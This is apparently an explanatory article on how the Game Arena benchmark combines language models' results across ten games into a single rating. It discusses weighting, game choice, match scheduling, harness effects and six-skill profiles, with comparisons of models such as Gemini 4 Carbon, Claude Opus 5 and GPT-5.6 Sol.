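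Weighting games equally doesn't give them equal influence on the combined ranking. Chess ratings for the 39 models span 1,648 points, while bargaining ratings span 317. A game in which the better model nearly always wins moves the combined ratings further than one with many close results. The difference in influence can be large. In *SocialGym* (2026), which tested ten models on 18 games, the six games about hidden roles reproduced the overall ranking by themselves, while another group of games gave a ranking almost unrelated to it, with a correlation of 0.04.

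The choice of games also affects the ranking. Half of Game Arena's weight goes to board games with no hidden information, which favors models that are good at those over models that are good at negotiating. Six other ways of combining the results change the ranking only moderately, and at least four of the top five models stay in the top five. But all six use the same ten games, so they don't show how much the ranking depends on which games were chosen.

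Plomecka and colleagues anchor the ratings by holding the average of 15 unchanged models fixed as new models are added. All the players are language models, so the combined rating still isn't linked to human ratings.

### First overall and last at Dots and Boxes

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the combined ranking with 424 points, 63 more than the next model. It ranks first in six games and second in two, but last of 39 at Dots and Boxes, a weakness that the combined rating doesn't show. It produced more than twice as much text per turn in that game as any other model, so its poor result may have more to do with how it handles that test than with its ability to plan.

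Combining games also shrinks the differences between models. If one model beats another 99% of the time in one game and half the time in a second, it leads by 798 rating points in the first and 0 in the second, an average of 399. But its average win rate across the two games is 74.5%, which gives a lead of only 186 points. In Game Arena, the average gap between two models is 235 points within a game but 92 on the combined scale.

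A single number can't fit ten different gaps, so a model's rating depends on which opponents it plays. Game Arena saves money by scheduling fewer matches between two models once it is confident which is better. In a simulation that added each model again as a newcomer, the top three finished 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, mainly because they played a larger share of their matches against close rivals. The published margins of error, about 7 points either way, account for chance in the results but not for this effect.

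The software that connects a model to the games can matter even more. When Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models with an updated version of this software, all eight gained between 21 and 101 points. The 15 models they did not retest moved by no more than 27 points. The largest gain, 101 points, is about the gap between fifth and twenty-first place.

### Skill profiles

Plomecka and colleagues also score each model on six skills to show what the combined number leaves out. The skills are planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, understanding other players, and language. Fifteen AI researchers rated how much each game demands each skill, from 0 to 5, skipping games they didn't know. A model's score for a skill is its average margin over the other models, weighted toward games that demand more of that skill.

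Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol once had combined ratings only four points apart, at 247 and 243, but each did better at different games in direct matches. At the four board games other than chess, Opus won 54, lost 13 and drew one. Sol won all eight chess games, 118 of 200 poker matches, and eight bargaining matches to Opus's two, with 12 draws. Someone choosing a model to negotiate would learn more from the bargaining results than from the combined ratings.

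The reasons for the difference are less clear. Opus wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the four board games it won, and Sol wrote about twice as much as Opus in poker and bargaining. Each model may have put more effort into some games than others. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because Opus also wrote three times as much in the coin game and only tied.

The profiles also can't separate skills that always appear together. The researchers gave Lines of Action 4.67 each for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and the other board games also scored high on all three. A model that wins at them gets credit for all three skills, even if it has only one. By contrast, the word game alone accounts for about 70% of the suite's total demand for language. Opus has no current results in that game, so its language score comes almost entirely from bargaining and poker.

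Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top for all six skills, even though Dots and Boxes is rated 4 for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning. To find out whether a high planning score means a model plans well, researchers would have to compare planning scores with results on planning tasks outside the games, such as drawing up a work schedule under constraints.
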